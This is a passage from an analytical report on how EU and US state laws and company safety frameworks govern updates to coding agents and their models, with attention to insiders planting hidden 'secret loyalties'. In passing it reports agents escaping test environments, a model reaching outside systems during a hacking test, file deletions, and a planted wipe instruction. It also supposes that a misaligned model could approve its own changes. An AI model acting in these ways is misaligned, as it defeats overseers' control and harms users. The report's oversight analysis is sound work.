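| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Probably, if one company makes both client and model | Risk assessment and security requirements, from December 2027 | Reports within 24 and 72 hours, since September 2026 |
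| AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | No | Yes | Documentation, plus testing for the most capable models | Incident reports, inspections, restrictions and fines |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | Published safety framework and a report on the model | Report within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | Similar to California, from January 2027 | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes | Similar to California, from January 2027 | Report within 72 hours, and a yearly audit from 2028 |

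### A law that favours automatic updates

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from December 11, 2027. From then, products must install security updates automatically by default where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows this is appropriate. Users must be able to opt out easily or postpone an update temporarily. Manufacturers must distribute updates securely and keep each security update available for at least ten years.

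The Act will therefore make update channels more common. The opt-out covers security updates, and users have no matching right to refuse a new feature, a changed feature flag or a new model. But manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from feature updates where technically feasible. If Anthropic separated them, a Claude Code user could refuse new features and still get the security fixes. A company that ships its whole program as one file might argue that separating them isn't feasible.

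Products must also protect "commands, programs and configuration" against changes the user hasn't authorised. The drafters presumably had intruders in mind, but a user could argue that a provider also breaks this rule by remotely loosening a permission setting. The provider would probably reply that the user agreed to such changes in the terms of service. No court can settle the question until the rule applies.

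For most products, the manufacturer assesses its own compliance. Operating systems, browsers and some other products face a stricter procedure, and firewalls and certain container systems need an outside assessor. Coding agents are in neither group, so they won't need the outside assessment required for some of the software used to confine them.

An update requires a new assessment only if it is a *substantial modification*, meaning that it changes the product's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the security requirements. An ordinary security fix normally doesn't count, but a new feature that gives attackers another way in can. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security company SCHUTZWERK, recommends checking the security effects of every release, because even a small convenience feature can expose new data or login tokens. At the pace of its releases in early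 November, Anthropic would need to do a check about every other day. Anthropic would do these checks itself, so an insider with enough authority over releases could approve them too.

### Reports within a day

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. Manufacturers file these reports on the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, the official website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users.

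An incident is severe if it could lead to malicious code running on a user's system, even if it hasn't yet. The instruction in Amazon Q to wipe computers would probably have qualified, although it failed. GPT-5.6's deletion of users' files might have qualified too, because an incident that threatens important data can count. Both happened before the duty began. SCHUTZWERK notes that the duty also covers products already on the market.

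The 24 hours start when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain about the problem. The reporting website doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The authorities therefore can't tell from the form alone whether a company waited too long.

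These reports should help against outside attacks and accidents, which the company did not intend and can warn others about. They will do little about a deliberate change by the company's leaders, who would have to report themselves. They may help more against an employee acting alone, since the rest of the company would have a legal duty to report what it found.

### When the model counts as part of the product

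The Cyber Resilience Act covers a program together with its *remote data processing*. SCHUTZWERK explains that processing on a remote server is part of the product if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and if the manufacturer developed the server software or had it developed under its own responsibility.

Claude seems to meet this test when it powers Claude Code, because the agent can do very little without a model and Anthropic makes both. The same goes for OpenAI's models in Codex. A model change that made the agent less secure could then be a substantial modification and require a new assessment, which is the closest EU product law comes to treating a model change as a software update.

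Regulators would have good grounds to apply the Act to changes in a model's weights, because the Act's preamble states that manufacturers should secure the products it covers in their entirety, wherever the processing takes place. A provider might object that the Act defines software as computer code, while weights are numbers produced by training, and retraining can change them without changing the code that runs them.

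The argument for including the model is much weaker when different companies make the client and the model. Cursor didn't design Claude, and nobody built Claude specifically for Cursor. In a similar case, SCHUTZWERK says that a general storage service from another supplier normally isn't part of the product, but the manufacturer must assess it like any other outside component. Cursor would therefore have to consider how a change to Claude could affect its users, while Anthropic would have no direct duty to those users under this part of the Act. This gap is serious because many clients rely on the same few models.

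People who use an agent only in a browser may get no protection from the Act either. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the Act generally doesn't cover software that users only access remotely. Publishing the client's source code doesn't necessarily exempt a company. Orrick explains that free software can still count as a commercial product if it earns money for another service, as Codex arguably does for ChatGPT subscriptions.

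Orrick and SCHUTZWERK seem to disagree about whether a manufacturer's update servers count as part of its product. According to Orrick, the European Commission's July 2026 guidance excludes the infrastructure that distributes security updates, because it belongs to the manufacturer's internal systems. SCHUTZWERK counts an update service run by the manufacturer as part of the product. They may be describing different parts of the same system, with Orrick referring to the internal systems that prepare an update and SCHUTZWERK to the service that a customer's program contacts. Either way, manufacturers must distribute updates securely.

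### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act's duties apply wherever people use the model, including inside another company's client. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

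The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a provider's later training of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date, but it doesn't have to start compliance over as if the retrained model were new. Users may not learn of the change, because much of this documentation goes to regulators and companies that build on the model.

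The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, goes further. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on a high-risk model around the time of release and revise it if later changes undermine its conclusions. Their safeguards against insiders include background checks on people with access to unreleased models and checks for tampering in the training data. Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that the data checks should help most against secret loyalties.

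The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to inspect models may matter more than the fines. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's weights, source code and the servers that run it. Its experts can get any level of access that the provider's employees have.

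The Commission can also make the provider turn off any logging that would track the work of the Commission's experts. This would make it harder for someone at the company who had planted a secret loyalty in the model to learn which triggers the experts were trying. The experts could still miss a loyalty designed to evade their tools.

These are powers to investigate, and nothing requires the Commission to inspect a model before each release. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there are initial grounds to think the provider has broken the law and there is a risk of serious damage. But a changed model would probably reach most users before the Commission heard of a problem. If the Commission later seeks a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

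Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents got out of test environments.

### Three state laws, but no notice to users

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the other two. All three concern *frontier models*, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws apply to developers based outside these states if people there can use their models.

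None of the three seems to require a provider to tell users that the model behind their installed agent has changed. The nearest duty in California is for a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, which it can do on its website without sending anything to users. A smaller change, such as an edited system message, probably wouldn't require a report.

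Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, developers have 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

But most harm from a coding agent probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident. In California, an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Neither the deleted home folders nor a change that copied source code from a thousand companies would meet that test, though the copying might qualify under another part of the definition if the damage exceeded a billion dollars.

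California's rules on published safety frameworks are more relevant to changes made by insiders. They require a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes by people inside or outside the company. A change ordered by the chief executive may well be authorised, in which case this requirement would not cover it.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, an outside auditor will check each year whether a large developer complies with the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden, and keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. Developers must also normally send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of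 models, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). These summaries could reveal problems before customers get a model.

An auditor can check whether the company has a sound procedure for approving models and follows it, but can't examine every change, and the audit doesn't cover client updates. The audit should make it harder for one employee to bypass the procedure, but it constrains the people who wrote the procedure less.

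### Who approves a release inside the company

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relates the company's practices to legal requirements, including California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May but described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides and can overrule the group. The Preparedness Framework concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself, so it might not cover a model's tendency to delete folders by mistake.

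OpenAI had to revise its rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a hacking test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that kind and tightened permissions across its research systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release. OpenAI now also prepares *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough.

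OpenAI can now stop a model's output in a training job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This wouldn't necessarily help customers, because their agents use released models on other systems.

OpenAI made its most relevant promises about ordinary model changes after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test some models early and to announce even subtle updates. These promises would help against accidents, but probably not against behaviour deliberately trained into a model to appear only under specific conditions.

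Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, the chief executive and a designated safety officer together made the final decision on whether to release a model that needed stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) requires a corporate governance body to accept a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities.

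Anthropic was unusually open about the limits of its protection against insiders. The security standard it adopted for its strongest models in May 2025 required two people to authorise access to the weights, but Anthropic said the standard wasn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or employees recruited by a state. Measures like these are also better suited to preventing theft than tampering, because someone who wants to plant a hidden loyalty in a model doesn't need to steal the weights and may already have a legitimate reason to change the training data.

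As far as their public documents show, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed:

- how many people must approve a client release, a feature flag or an edit to the system message
- whether one person can switch every user to a different model at once
- what share of users gets a new model first, and how long the company waits before giving it to the rest
- whether anyone confirms that the model on the servers is the one the reviewers tested

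Requiring a second approver can greatly reduce the risk of a harmful release. Suppose 200 employees can each release a change alone, and each has a one in 10,000 chance in a given year of being willing to release a harmful one. The chance that at least one is willing is about 200 × 0.0001, or 2%. If a release needs two of them, there are 19,900 possible pairs, and the chance of a willing pair is about 19,900 × 0.0001², or 0.02%, which is a hundredth of the risk with one approver.

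The calculation assumes that the two people decide independently and that each would recognise a harmful change by the other. Most of the benefit disappears if a manager can order both to approve, or if one approves without looking at the change. If the company uses its own model as the second reviewer, a misaligned model could approve its own work.
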